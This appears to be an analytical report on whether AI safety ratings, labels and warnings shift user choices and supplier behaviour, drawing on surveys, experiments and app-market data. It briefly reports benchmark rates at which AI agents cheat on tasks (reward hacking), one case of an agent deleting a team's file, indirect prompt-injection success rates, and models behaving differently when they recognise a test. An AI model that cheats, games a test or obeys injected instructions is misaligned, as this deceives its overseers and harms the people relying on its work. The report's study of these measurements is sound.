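Participants showed clearer concern about privacy once they learned what had happened to them. People whose data had leaked raised their bids for the label by about three to four coins, while people who had lost the lottery hardly changed theirs. This suggests that demand for safety labels could also rise after an incident.

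Pfeuffer (2025), in *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, asked 102 people about a smart fridge and a voice assistant with labels for low, intermediate or high data security and privacy. The higher the level on the label, the more participants trusted the product and the larger the price increase they called acceptable, though they did not have to pay it. Each participant saw all three levels, which made the differences easy to notice.

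Participants had also rated the products before seeing any label, and they trusted an unlabelled product about as much as one with an intermediate label. A company with a poor product would therefore do better to show no label than a bad one. Users may likewise trust an unrated AI model about as much as one with an intermediate rating, as diners in Los Angeles County may have done with restaurants that displayed no grade.

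Certificates have shown less effect. In *Formal verification for roboadvisors* (2025), Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and deciding how much of it to let an adviser invest. Each participant got one of four advisers: an AI program with no assurance, a program with a certificate from the well-known German testing organisation TÜV, a program with a mathematical proof that it would respect the client's preferences, or a certified human.

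| Adviser | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|
| AI program, no assurance | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| AI program, certified | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| AI program, mathematically proven | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | €59,696 | €62,500 |

The differences among the three AI programs were not statistically significant, and trust did not rise with the level of assurance. The certificate and the proof may still have had an effect, because each group had about 130 people and individual investments varied so much that the experiment could easily have missed a difference of several thousand euros. The certificate covered standards and processes, and its description rightly warned that it did not guarantee that the program worked correctly. That warning may also have weakened the certificate's effect on trust.

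The mathematical proof made people feel that they understood the adviser better, but they didn't trust it more. News of the investment's outcome affected trust much more. The researchers told half of the participants that the adviser had made 10% a year over five years and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. Trust differed substantially between the two groups, even though one investment result is poor evidence of an adviser's quality, particularly when the researchers had named market conditions as part of the cause.

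### Warnings on a chatbot already in use

A pupil whose school chose the tutoring app can read a warning about it but can't switch to another. For such users, a label can reduce harm only by changing how they use the system or how much they let it influence them. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues tested whether labels do this in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026). Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong.

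In the experiment, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed it to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified. Some participants saw no label. Others saw one of three banners above the chat throughout the conversation:

- a notice that the chatbot was AI and not human
- a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong
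- the same warning, plus a statement that this harms people's relationships and well-being

The plain notice had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The two fuller warnings slightly lowered trust in the chatbot's morals, by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations, and people's stated likelihood of using it again, by 0.11 to 0.15. Participants who saw the warnings felt just as understood and validated by the chatbot as those who saw no label.

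The advice seems to have kept most of its influence. The warnings did not detectably reduce people's belief that they had been in the right, or increase their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The evidence that the warnings don't work is good but incomplete. Before the experiment, the researchers set 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect worth caring about. For the strongest warning, the results rule out an effect of that size on willingness to repair. They don't rule out one on people's belief that they were right, because the confidence intervals for the two fuller warnings allow a reduction of up to about 0.2 standard deviations.

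Each participant had only one short conversation, and a warning might work differently over months, either because people absorb its message or because they stop noticing it. In an open market, some users might also leave, given the lower likelihood of returning. Those who stayed would still be using a model that flatters them and would be only slightly warier of it. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend changing how the model behaves, which would protect users whether or not they read the banner. Lawmakers have proposed AI notices and warnings, especially to protect minors, but the plainest of these had no detectable effect in the study.

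### The move from ChatGPT to Claude

In February 2026, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let the military use its Claude models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to let them be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recounts in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*. People online called for users to cancel ChatGPT and shared guides to moving to Claude.

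The reaction showed up in app data within a day. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports figures from the market research firm Sensor Tower. US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% on Saturday 28 February from the day before, and from then until 3 March they averaged three times their level over the previous 30 days. One-star reviews of ChatGPT rose 775% that Saturday. Claude's US downloads rose 37% on Friday 27 February and another 51% on Saturday, when Claude became the top app in Apple's US App Store. On Monday 2 March, it passed ChatGPT in daily US downloads for the first time.

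These percentages make the movement look larger than it was. Sensor Tower did not publish the number of uninstalls, and ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times the size of Claude's. If 1% of ChatGPT's mobile users had moved to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by 60% while ChatGPT's fell by 1%. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell 13% on the Saturday, but some of that drop was probably due to the weekend, because Lee puts them only 2% below the previous week. The organisers of the "QuitGPT" campaign claimed 1.5 million participants, but Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* explains that this included people who had only shared a message or registered on a website.

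This was a response to news about how two companies had behaved, and no rating seems to have played a part. In the latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's index at the time, Anthropic and OpenAI both had a C+, so a user who followed the grades had no reason to prefer either. The dispute was also about how the military might use the models, and nothing in the news suggested that ChatGPT had become less safe for its users. Even the difference in conduct was open to argument, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said its deal contained the same core protections that Anthropic had demanded.

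Unlike most ratings, the news also reached people who had never looked for information about AI safety, and it gave them a simple choice between two well-known companies. Switching apps was easy, and Claude had recently added a feature for importing a user's memory from another chatbot. The episode shows that many AI users will switch when a story reaches them and switching is easy, but it is much weaker evidence that they would respond to a C+ safety rating on a website.

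Analysts disagree about how much of Claude's rise came from the dispute. Claude rose from 124th in the App Store on 28 January to 42nd just before Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, so it was climbing well before the Pentagon story broke. The data firm Apptopia (2026) attributed Claude's success largely to product improvements and advertising, and noted that the app's user retention had been improving for seven months. Its rival Sensor Tower gave the dispute more credit.

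Better products and advertising can explain a steady climb over several weeks, but not a near-quadrupling of ChatGPT's uninstalls overnight. The dispute almost certainly caused most of that jump. It is less clear how many of Claude's new users came because of it. Downloads of Google's Gemini, which had no part in the dispute, also grew by 9% over those days, compared with a usual 2%. Blacker (2026), writing for Apptopia, reports that the US market for chatbot apps grew 5% from February to March, and that ChatGPT's competitors accounted for almost all of that growth. Some of Claude's new users may therefore have been new to chatbots, or may have kept ChatGPT as well.

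### How long the switching lasted

Claude led the App Store only briefly. ChatGPT was back at the top by 9 March, according to TBPN Digest's *The Anthropic vs. OpenAI app store war* (2026). But App Store rankings reflect new downloads, so they can't show whether people who had already switched to Claude kept using it.

Surveys are better suited to that question. The research group Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked representative samples of American adults which AI services they had used in the past week.

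| Survey dates in 2026 | Adults who had used Claude in the past week | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3–5 March | 3.0% | 2.4% to 3.6% |
| 13–15 March | 4.4% | 3.7% to 5.2% |
| 3–5 April | 4.3% | 3.4% to 5.4% |

Claude's use appears to have risen in early March and held steady for at least three weeks. Claude was the only service in the survey with a statistically significant upward trend, but the result was borderline and not significant after correcting for the testing of ten services. The survey has no data from before the dispute, so it can't show how much Claude gained in the first few days. It also doesn't show why people used Claude.

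ChatGPT's longer decline is hard to attribute to the boycott. In early February, before the dispute, Fortune (2026) reported Apptopia figures showing that ChatGPT's share of the chatbot app market had fallen from 69.1% to 45.3% in about a year. Sensor Tower, which uses a different method, put ChatGPT's share at more than half at the start of 2026 and 46.4% on 31 May (Pearl, 2026, *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half*). Neither series shows the decline speeding up after February.

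ChatGPT kept growing in absolute terms and had passed a billion monthly app users by June, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). In *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026), Hale presents Gemini as the main challenger. Any lasting effect of the boycott on ChatGPT was too small to distinguish from a trend that was already under way.

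### Use after a new AI Safety Index

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of AI use before and after a release of the AI Safety Index. The Summer 2026 edition would have been a reasonable test, because OpenAI's grade fell while Anthropic's stayed the same. A researcher could have checked whether users moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in the following weeks, as Dafny and Dranove did for health plans.

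Existing surveys would probably be too small to detect whether a new safety grade changed how many people use a model. Suppose a grade raised the number of Claude users by a tenth, about the same proportional change as a high-mortality flag caused at a New York hospital. A 3.0% share of adults would become 3.3%, a difference well within the margin of error of Epoch AI's first survey of about 2,000 people. To detect it reliably, a researcher would need more than 50,000 respondents before the grade's release and as many after it. Download and usage records from app stores or providers could reveal the change with less effort, but researchers would have to rule out new models and advertising campaigns as causes.

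## Who follows ratings and who is left out

The effects measured so far are averages, which can hide large differences between groups. Someone may keep using a low-rated AI model because they have never heard of the rating, don't care about it, can't afford a better model, or didn't choose the model themselves. The reason matters because publicity can inform only people who hadn't heard of the rating, and a discount helps only those who couldn't afford a better model.

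Each reason affects a different part of the choice model. A buyer who never sees the rating keeps their earlier belief, so expected safety, E(s | r), doesn't change. A buyer who doesn't care about safety has a safety weight, w, close to zero. For a buyer with little money, a higher price can outweigh a gain in safety that a richer buyer would pay for. If somebody else makes the choice, the user's own values don't affect it.

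### Nursing homes and schools

In late 2008, the US government began rating nursing homes from one to five stars. *Nursing Home 5-Star Rating System Exacerbates Disparities in Quality, by Payer Source* (Konetzka et al., 2015) compared residents on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, with other residents. Over time, both groups lived in better-rated homes. But by 2010, the chance of choosing a top-rated home had risen much less for people on Medicaid, which widened the gap between the groups.

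A rating can help both richer and poorer users and still open a gap between them. Suppose that 100 richer and 100 poorer users each split evenly between model A, which gives a user one harmful answer a year, and model B, which gives ten. Both groups average 5.5 harmful answers per person a year. A rating then leads 20 of the richer users and five of the poorer ones to switch from B to A. The richer group's average falls to 3.7 and the poorer group's to 5.05. Nobody is worse off, but the poorer group now averages 1.35 more harmful answers per person than the richer group.

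Konetzka and colleagues found that the Medicaid residents' gains came mostly from homes that raised their own ratings, and much less from residents choosing different homes. If the higher ratings reflected better care, improvements at the homes helped people who had benefited little from choosing between them. They also found signs that location limited Medicaid residents' options, because good homes tended to be near wealthier areas. Someone who knew and cared about the stars might have had no five-star home nearby.

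School ratings seem to have had a similar effect on neighbourhoods. In *Digitization and Divergence* (2019), Hasan and Kumar studied the spread of GreatSchools' online ratings across the United States between 2006 and 2015. As the ratings became available, communities drew further apart in house prices, incomes, education levels and racial composition. They conclude that affluent, educated families were better able to use the information. These families were probably both more likely to look up the ratings and more able to afford a house near a good school, so the study doesn't show how much of the divergence was due to knowledge and how much to money.

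School ratings can leave poorer families worse off than before, because good schools have a limited number of places and each family that buys a house nearby makes the area more expensive for the next. AI ratings are less likely to push poorer users out of the safer product, because a provider with enough computing power can serve another million people without turning anyone away, though the ratings could still help richer users more.

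### Buyers who ignore the label

People can also ignore a rating they are shown. American refrigerators carry a compulsory label estimating their yearly running cost, and some also carry the Energy Star, a government-backed mark for efficient products. Houde (2018), in *How Consumers Respond to Product Certification and the Value of Energy Information*, used purchase data to work out which information buyers followed. Some buyers appeared to rely on the Energy Star, some on running costs, and some on neither.

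AI buyers could divide in much the same way. One school might pick the app whose model comes from the company with the best letter grade. Another might look up how the model responds to distressed teenagers, and a third might consider only price and features. The letter grade would influence only the first school's choice.

Purchase data can't show why some buyers respond to neither label. They may not understand the labels, not care about electricity use, or have worked out that the saving was too small to matter. A refrigerator buyer who ignores the label pays for any extra electricity, whereas many AI harms fall on people other than the user.

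### Renters and their landlords

Renters usually have no say in which refrigerator they get. *Evaluating the Slow Adoption of Energy Efficient Investments* (Davis, 2012) found that American renters were less likely than homeowners to have energy-efficient refrigerators, clothes washers and dishwashers, after accounting for income and other household characteristics. Renters and owners may differ in ways the data don't capture, but the pattern is what economists would expect when landlords buy the appliances and tenants pay the electricity bills.

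This is a split incentive, in which one party chooses the product and another bears its costs or risks. The person choosing will buy the better product only if

b + m ≥ c

where c is the extra cost of the better product, b is the part of the benefit that goes to the person choosing, and m is the extra amount that they can charge the user. The benefit to the user affects the decision only through m.

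Suppose an efficient refrigerator costs a landlord $100 more and would save the tenant $200 in electricity over its life. The landlord pays none of the electricity bill, so b is zero. If tenants don't notice the refrigerator when they view the flat, m is also zero, and the landlord buys the cheaper one. If the advertisement included an efficiency rating and tenants would pay $120 more in rent over the refrigerator's life, the landlord would buy the efficient one. A rating can help people who don't choose the product, but only if they see it before they sign and understand how it applies to what they are getting.

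### Which assistants Americans use

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence on AI users, from a June 2026 survey of 1,999 American adults who had used an AI assistant in the past month. Zou works at Profound, a company that helps brands track how they appear in chatbots' answers. The survey covered use, payment, trust and privacy but not safety ratings, so it shows who might be able to follow a rating but not who does.

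The table shows the survey's results alongside each company's overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index. The payment columns give percentages of each assistant's own users.

| Assistant | Used in past month | Main assistant | Users who pay themselves | Users whose employer or school pays | Company's safety grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 85.7% | 58.2% | 25% | 7% | C |
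| Gemini | 77.4% | 25.4% | 12% | 6% | C |
| Copilot | 35.0% | 4.1% | 8% | 20% | not graded |
| Claude | 34.1% | 7.0% | 23% | 11% | C+ |
| Meta AI | 20.5% | 0.6% | not reported | not reported | D+ |
| Grok | 19.9% | 1.8% | 18% | 3% | F |
| Perplexity | 10.1% | 0.5% | 21% | 9% | not graded |
| DeepSeek | 9.7% | 0.6% | 15% | 5% | F |

About 84% of these users rely mainly on an assistant from a company graded C, and only 2.4% on one from a company graded F. Even if everyone whose main assistant was Grok or DeepSeek left because of the grades, very few people would move. A fifth of the sample had used Grok in the past month, though, so occasional use is much more common. The survey left out teenagers, the group for whom Common Sense Media judged Grok unsafe.

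About one in five of these AI users had never heard of Claude, even though its maker has the best grade in the index. Nearly all of them know ChatGPT and Gemini and could follow a comparison of the two, but many would need to learn what Claude is before they could act on a recommendation to use it.

The sample probably contains unusually keen AI users. Zou recruited people through Prolific, an online panel of paid research participants, and weighted the results to match the age and education of American AI users. A third of the sample had used Claude in the past month, but Epoch AI and Ipsos found in April that only 4.3% of all American adults had used it in the past week. The two surveys cover different populations and periods, and Claude's user base may have grown between them. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that people on the panel try more AI tools than most users do, and weighting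 by age and education can't correct for that.

Four in five people in the sample had tried a second assistant, and about 43% had different main assistants for different tasks. That share was 51% among people who mainly used Claude and 38% among those who mainly used Gemini. Someone who divides tasks this way could follow a rating for one kind of task and ignore it for the rest.

### Income and the best-graded company

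Zou found that the share of people earning over $100,000 a year was 20 percentage points higher among those who mainly use Claude than among those who mainly use Gemini. Incomes did not clearly differ overall between Claude's and ChatGPT's users. Claude's main users are younger, averaging 33, compared with 38 for ChatGPT's and 42 for Gemini's.

Richer people here use the product from the better-graded company, which resembles the nursing-home result, but the kind of work they do is a more likely explanation than safety grades. Claude was the main assistant for 33% of coding tasks but for only 7% of users overall. Coding was about twice as common among people in the information industry as among those in other industries (60% against 29%). Jobs that involve coding often pay well, so richer users could have come to use Claude without seeing a rating.

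Lower-income users don't seem to care less about protecting themselves. Zou counted how many of five privacy measures each person had used, such as deleting their history or paying for a more private plan. After accounting for concern, education, age and other factors, lower-income users had used slightly more of them. Privacy is not the same as safety, but this is a reason to doubt that poorer users would ignore a safety rating out of indifference.

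### What users know and what they would pay

More than 80% of the people in Zou's survey were concerned about how companies use their conversations. Yet roughly 60% did not know whether their assistant used those conversations for training, and only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Concern was about as common among older users as younger ones, but the oldest users were half as likely as the youngest to know their assistant's training policy.

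Zou concludes that people fail to protect themselves mainly because they lack information. People who knew the training policy had used 0.34 more of the five privacy measures than those who did not. But each extra point of concern on a five-point scale went with 0.17 more measures, which comes to about 0.67 between the least and most concerned people, twice the difference for knowledge. It is also uncertain whether knowing the policy leads people to act, because someone who opens the privacy settings to switch off training learns the policy in the process. The survey shows that ignorance is common, but not that telling people about a risk would make most of them act.

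A larger international survey also suggests that many people use AI without trusting it. *What Users Think of Generative AI* (Hossain, Jahan and Shammo, 2026) cites a 2025 study of 48,000 people in 47 countries in which 66% used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it, so at least 20% used it regularly without being willing to trust it. A poor safety rating might only confirm what these users already suspect.

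Most users also pay nothing. Among the seven assistants for which Zou reports payments, between 66% and 82% of users had no paid plan, either their own or through an employer or school. Providers often reserve their newest models for subscribers, so people on free plans may not be using the model a rater tested, and may not know which model they are using.

Zou measured what people would pay for by showing each participant six pairs of imaginary plans. The plans varied in price and three features, and participants could choose either plan or neither.

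| Feature | Estimated value per month | Share of choices in which it was the main reason |
|---|---|---|
| No human reads the conversations | $11.20 | 29% |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | 16% |
| No training on the conversations | $2.97 | 16% |
| Lower price | not applicable | 38% |

Each extra dollar a month made people about one percentage point less likely to choose a plan. If a provider charged $5 more to cover better safeguards, people in this experiment would be about five points less likely to choose its plan, unless they thought the safeguards were worth the money. They valued keeping humans out of their conversations at $15.24 for highly sensitive tasks, compared with $9.45 for tasks that weren't sensitive.

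These values probably represent the people least able to pay poorly. Zou left out the cases in which participants chose neither plan, so anyone who found both too expensive did not affect the estimates for that pair of plans. Zou broke the values down by sensitivity and concern but not by income. Nobody in the experiment had to pay, which tends to make people overstate what they would pay.

Hossain and colleagues found similar complaints about money in 17,012 app-store reviews of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude, DeepSeek and Perplexity, written between September 2025 and May 2026. Their software classed as negative 73% of reviews about subscription prices, 91% of those about advertising and 89% of those about logging in. The main complaints were about everyday annoyances rather than safety. This is only weak evidence that users don't care about safety, because the software was poor at recognising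 abstract topics such as trust and privacy, and because people can't complain about a harm they haven't noticed.

### Trust among users and non-users

People who have never looked up a rating may rely on their trust in a provider instead. Zou asked participants which providers they trusted most, then compared the answers of each assistant's users with those of people who knew of it but didn't use it.

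| Assistant | Non-users who put it in their top three | Users who put it in their top three |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 54% | about 78% |
| Claude | 41% | 76% |
| Gemini | 60% | not reported |

Claude had the largest gap in trust between users and non-users, mostly because non-users trusted it much less than Gemini and ChatGPT. Claude's users trusted it about as much as ChatGPT's users trusted ChatGPT. Zou takes the gap as a sign that newer assistants have to earn trust through use, but non-users may have trusted Gemini and ChatGPT more because they recognised Google and OpenAI. The safety grades hadn't led them to trust Claude more than the other two.

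When people ranked two assistants against each other, the order was different. Of those who ranked both, 59% put Claude above ChatGPT and 66% put it above Gemini, while 60% put ChatGPT above Gemini. This order matches the three companies' scores in the AI Safety Index, but that doesn't show that users had read the index or noticed the same things as its reviewers. Many people start with ChatGPT because it is the best-known assistant, but Claude users have usually gone looking for an alternative, so they may have been inclined to trust it from the start.

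Zou acknowledges that a single survey can't show whether using an assistant makes people trust it or whether people use the assistants they already trust. This matters to raters because, if trust comes mainly from use, people who have grown comfortable with a low-rated assistant may be the hardest to persuade.

### Do safer models cost more?

Ratings will mostly help people with money if safer models cost more, but scores on Gray Swan's Reward Hacking test don't show such a simple relationship between price and safety.

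| Model | Type | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | closed, OpenAI's strongest public model | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | closed, below Astra in OpenAI's range | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | closed | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | closed | 8.0% |
| Four open-weight models | free to download | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | closed | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | closed, from Google's cheaper Flash line | 62.8% |

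The range for the four open-weight models comes from Faisal. All four did worse than the best closed models, so a buyer who can afford only an open-weight model would have to accept more cheating. But two closed models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, did worse than all four, so paying for a closed model doesn't guarantee a safer one.

Comparing models from the same company doesn't settle the matter either. OpenAI's Sol did almost as well as Astra, so a buyer can step down from a company's strongest model without losing much on this test. Google's Flash did far worse than Neon, but Flash is from an earlier generation, and newer models sometimes cheat much less, as Claude Opus 5.5 did compared with Opus 5. A fair test would compare cheap and expensive models from the same generation, using the full cost of finishing a task. The price per word can mislead because some models use many more words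 than others for the same task.

Cheating also adds to the cost of a cheap model. Suppose a buyer could spot every cheating run and repeat the task until the agent did it honestly. The average cost of an honest result would be

price per run / (1 − cheating rate)

At the rates in the table, Gemini 3.8 Flash would need about 2.7 runs for each honest result, and GPT-6.2 Astra would need about 1.01. Flash would save money only if each run cost less than about three-eighths of the price of an Astra run. Cheating rates in everyday work may be quite different from those in Gray Swan's scenarios, and an honest result can still be wrong. A buyer who can't spot the cheating would see only the lower price, and the harm might fall on somebody else, like the team whose file the agent deleted in Faisal's example.

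The gap between open-weight and closed models is wider on Gray Swan's test of resistance to hidden instructions (indirect prompt injection). The Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives a 94.3% chance that at least one of 15 different attacks succeeds against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, compared with 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A tutoring app that only chats is less exposed to such attacks than one that reads web pages or files.

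### Who uses open-weight models

Many people who use open-weight models don't know it, so it is hard to find out who relies on them. DeepSeek's assistant is the one in Zou's survey most closely associated with open-weight models. About 45% of American AI users had heard of it and 9.7% had used it in the past month, but only 0.6% named it as their main assistant. These figures leave out everyone who uses an open-weight model inside another company's product. A pupil whose AI tutor runs on Kimi or Nemotron would probably name the tutor in a survey rather than the model.

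Download counts don't show who uses a model or how many people it serves. One download might serve a single hobbyist or a company with a million customers, and a company that runs the model on its own machines doesn't have to report its use to anyone. To learn whether small firms or poorer countries depend more on low-rated models, researchers would have to survey deployers or obtain usage records from the companies that host models for them, though those records would leave out firms that host their own.

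National rules make it even harder to compare countries. Hossain and colleagues note that Taiwan, parts of the US government and some European organisations banned DeepSeek over security worries after its debut in January 2025. Low use under a ban doesn't show that individuals read a safety rating or worried about a risk, because somebody else made the choice. Some app-store reviewers did raise concerns about their data and DeepSeek's Chinese origin, but the researchers treat this finding as exploratory.

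### Deployers as landlords

Employers already choose AI systems for many workers. In Zou's survey, 20% of Copilot's users had a plan that an employer or school paid for, and only 8% paid for their own. Among ChatGPT's paying users, 79% had bought the plan themselves. These figures understate how often someone else chooses the system, because they leave out free tools that an employer requires and models built into other software.

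A worker can sometimes open a different assistant for a task that their employer's tool handles badly, but users of a finished product usually can't. The company behind a tutoring app chooses the model, while pupils bear much of the risk. Suppose a safer model would cost the company an extra 50 cents per pupil each year and prevent $2 of harm per pupil. If the company receives only 20 cents of that benefit, for example through fewer complaints, it has no financial reason to switch. If schools could see which model the app used and would pay 40 cents more per pupil for the safer one, the company would gain 10 cents per pupil by switching.

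Schools often can't see which model an app uses, and Cisco warns that choices users can't see can affect how safe a system is. An app company that checks the scores can still choose badly. In Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, attacks made in a single message succeeded 2.19% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.74% against GPT-5.4, while attacks over several messages succeeded 11.16% and 24.68% of the time. A company choosing a model for a tutor that holds long conversations needs the multi-message results, but if it's in a hurry it might look only at the single-message ones, where the two models score almost the same.

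Companies that deploy open-weight models have more to check, because they may be running the model without the provider's filters. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, told TechCrunch that anyone hosting such a model for employees or others would want to know that it behaves reasonably by default. Gray Swan intends its tracker partly for businesses weighing the risks of particular models.

The harms that worry businesses may not be the ones that matter most to users. Artificial Analysis chose the harms for the first version of its safety index partly on industry partners' advice about which ones concerned them most. The index covers child safety and self-harm, which matter to schools, but leaves sycophancy and deception for a future version. A company building a tutor for schools could therefore pick the top-scoring model and still give pupils a tutor that flatters them.

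Deployers differ from landlords in ways that could make ratings more useful. A landlord may keep a refrigerator for 15 years, while an app company can often change models with a software update. Companies also have more reason than individual users to study benchmarks, because one decision covers all their customers and they could lose contracts after a public failure. When a rating persuades a company to switch, pupils who can't pay for their own assistant also benefit.

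## How suppliers improve, aim at cut-offs or inflate their scores

Pupils who can't choose their tutoring app become safer only if a supplier changes the product. A supplier with a poor rating can make its product safer, make it just safe enough to reach the next grade, or raise the score without changing the product. A leaderboard doesn't show which of these the supplier has done. Most measurements of these responses come from studies of surgeons, refrigerators and app stores. For AI, there are economic models, a simulation and some evidence on how AI models behave when they recognise a test.

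### Surgeons and their rank

Surgical report cards provide some of the best evidence that a rating can make suppliers improve. *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic* (Kolstad, 2013) examines how heart surgeons in Pennsylvania responded after the state introduced report cards. Surgeons responded four times as strongly to new information about their own performance that was unrelated to patient demand as they did to the prospect of gaining or losing income. Many apparently improved because they disliked doing worse than their peers.

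If AI companies react as surgeons did, a rating could make models safer even if few customers switch. But a surgeon is personally responsible for a patient, while hundreds of people share responsibility for a model and answer to investors. Surgeons were also responding to new information about their own performance. AI companies run their own safety tests, so their staff may learn little about their model from an outside score. They may be more surprised to learn that a rival did far better on the same test.

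Online sellers can also improve in response to ratings. *Platform Design and Innovation Incentives* (Leyden, 2021) cites research by Klein, Lambertz and Stahl on an improvement to eBay's review system. Buyers seem to have got better service afterwards, probably because existing sellers tried harder, since the mix of sellers did not change.

### Refrigerators at the Energy Star line

A refrigerator either has the Energy Star mark or doesn't, so a manufacturer gets no extra credit for beating the requirement. *Bunching with the Stars* (Houde, 2022) compared the electricity use of full-size American refrigerators with the legal maximum from 2003 to 2010. To earn the mark, a model had to use 10% less than the maximum until 2004, then 15% less, and 20% less from April 2008. Throughout, most models just met either the legal limit or the Energy Star requirement. Few used less than Energy Star required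 unless a stricter requirement was coming.

Efficiency improved alongside the bunching. Manufacturers usually had a year's notice of a new requirement and launched models that met it within that year. Between revisions, the share of models that only just met the legal limit tended to fall. The mark may have encouraged better technology, or manufacturers may have been competing on efficiency. Houde also says manufacturers may have held back better designs to avoid prompting a stricter requirement.

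Certified refrigerators cost buyers 1% to 6% more because of the mark, and manufacturers tended to sell both certified and uncertified models. An AI provider could likewise sell one model that barely earns a good safety label and a cheaper one that doesn't.

Raising a cut-off can also discourage suppliers. Leyden cites a study by Hui and colleagues of a change in eBay's standard for top sellers. Some sellers worked harder to stay above the cut-off, while others decided the label was no longer worth the effort and did less.

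Among AI ratings, MLCommons' five bands and pass-or-fail certificates are the most likely to cause bunching just above a cut-off. Gray Swan reports percentages, so a provider gets visible credit for every improvement. The AI Safety Index has letter grades, but a company would struggle to aim at a cut-off because reviewers choose their own weights.

### Why good suppliers don't always disclose

In theory, suppliers should publish their safety results without being forced to. If five providers' models deserve scores of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and buyers know these five scores but not which provider has which, they expect a 6 from everyone. The providers with a 10 and an 8 gain by publishing. Buyers then expect a 4 from the silent ones, the average of 6, 4 and 2, so the provider with a 6 publishes as well. That lowers the expectation to 3, and the provider with a 4 follows. Only the provider with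 a 2 stays silent, and buyers can infer its score.

Economists call this unravelling, and it depends on buyers treating a missing score as a bad sign. In Pfeuffer's experiment, people trusted an unlabelled product about as much as one with an intermediate label. If buyers in the example kept expecting a 6 from any provider that didn't publish, only the best two would publish. Unravelling can also stop early if testing is expensive, or if buyers can't tell a provider that hid a bad result from one that never ran the test.

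Voluntary disclosure about open-weight models is uneven. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Almost all had a model card, a document describing the model, but only 75.2% had fields specifically about safety. Safety sections often warned that a model might produce harmful content without explaining how anyone had tested it.

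Chae and colleagues compared 500 models and found that the more popular ones did not have more thorough safety documentation. Thoroughness varied much more by developer, with model cards from Meta and Google covering more safety topics than those for Alibaba's Qwen models. If users avoided models that disclosed little about safety, the most popular models would presumably disclose more. This is a weak test, though, because the researchers measured thoroughness by counting keywords, and even the least popular models in the sample had many downloads.

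### Ratings that rise faster than quality

Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) found that average seller ratings rose substantially in five online marketplaces. In a marketplace for freelance work, the share of workers with a perfect five-star rating grew from 33% to 85% in six years. Some of the increase reflects happier customers, but *Reputation in the Long-Run*, an early version of the research by Filippas and Horton, attributes at least 35% to 45% of the rise in one marketplace to customers applying lower standards.

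This kind of inflation doesn't require any seller to cheat. When most sellers have five stars, a four-star rating may lose a seller work. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) argues that customers leave five stars to avoid doing that harm. The average then rises, and four stars looks even worse to the next buyer. Customers in the early study were candid while their feedback was private, and ratings began to inflate once that feedback became public.

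Automated safety tests avoid this problem, but human reviewers could feel similar pressure, especially if their organisation needs companies to cooperate. The Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, which probably helps its reviewers to be candid. Raters paid by the companies they rate have a stronger reason to be generous.

App-store stars are also a weak guide to safety because they can reflect price. *Harvesting Ratings* models a market in which buyers can't tell whether a newcomer's good ratings come from high quality or low prices. Users face the same problem with AI apps, whose reviewers often complain about subscriptions and advertising. A free chatbot could have better reviews than a safer one that charges.

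Some suppliers inflate their ratings with fake reviews. In *Fake It Till You Make It*, Luca and Zervas (2016) used Yelp's filter to identify suspicious reviews and found that it had flagged about 16% of restaurant reviews. Restaurants with weak reputations were more likely to have suspicious positive reviews. The filter makes mistakes, so the true share of fake reviews could be higher or lower.

Suppliers can also misreport facts about themselves. Apple requires app developers to fill in a privacy label listing the data their app collects. For *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest* (2022), Koch and colleagues opened 1,687 iPhone apps and, without using them further, recorded the data they sent. At least 276, or 16%, sent data not listed on their labels. Some developers may have misunderstood the form or not known what third-party code in their apps was doing. AI raters face a similar risk when they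 rely on company questionnaires or model cards without checking them.

### Apple's rating resets

A rating system can also discourage improvement by accident. From 2008 to 2017, Apple's App Store reset an app's displayed rating whenever its developer released an update. The app then showed "No Ratings" until at least five people had rated the new version, so the developer of a 4.7-star app had to give up that rating to fix a bug. *Platform design can stifle innovation* explains that the policy seemed reasonable because it tied ratings to the current version and gave developers a second chance after a poor release.

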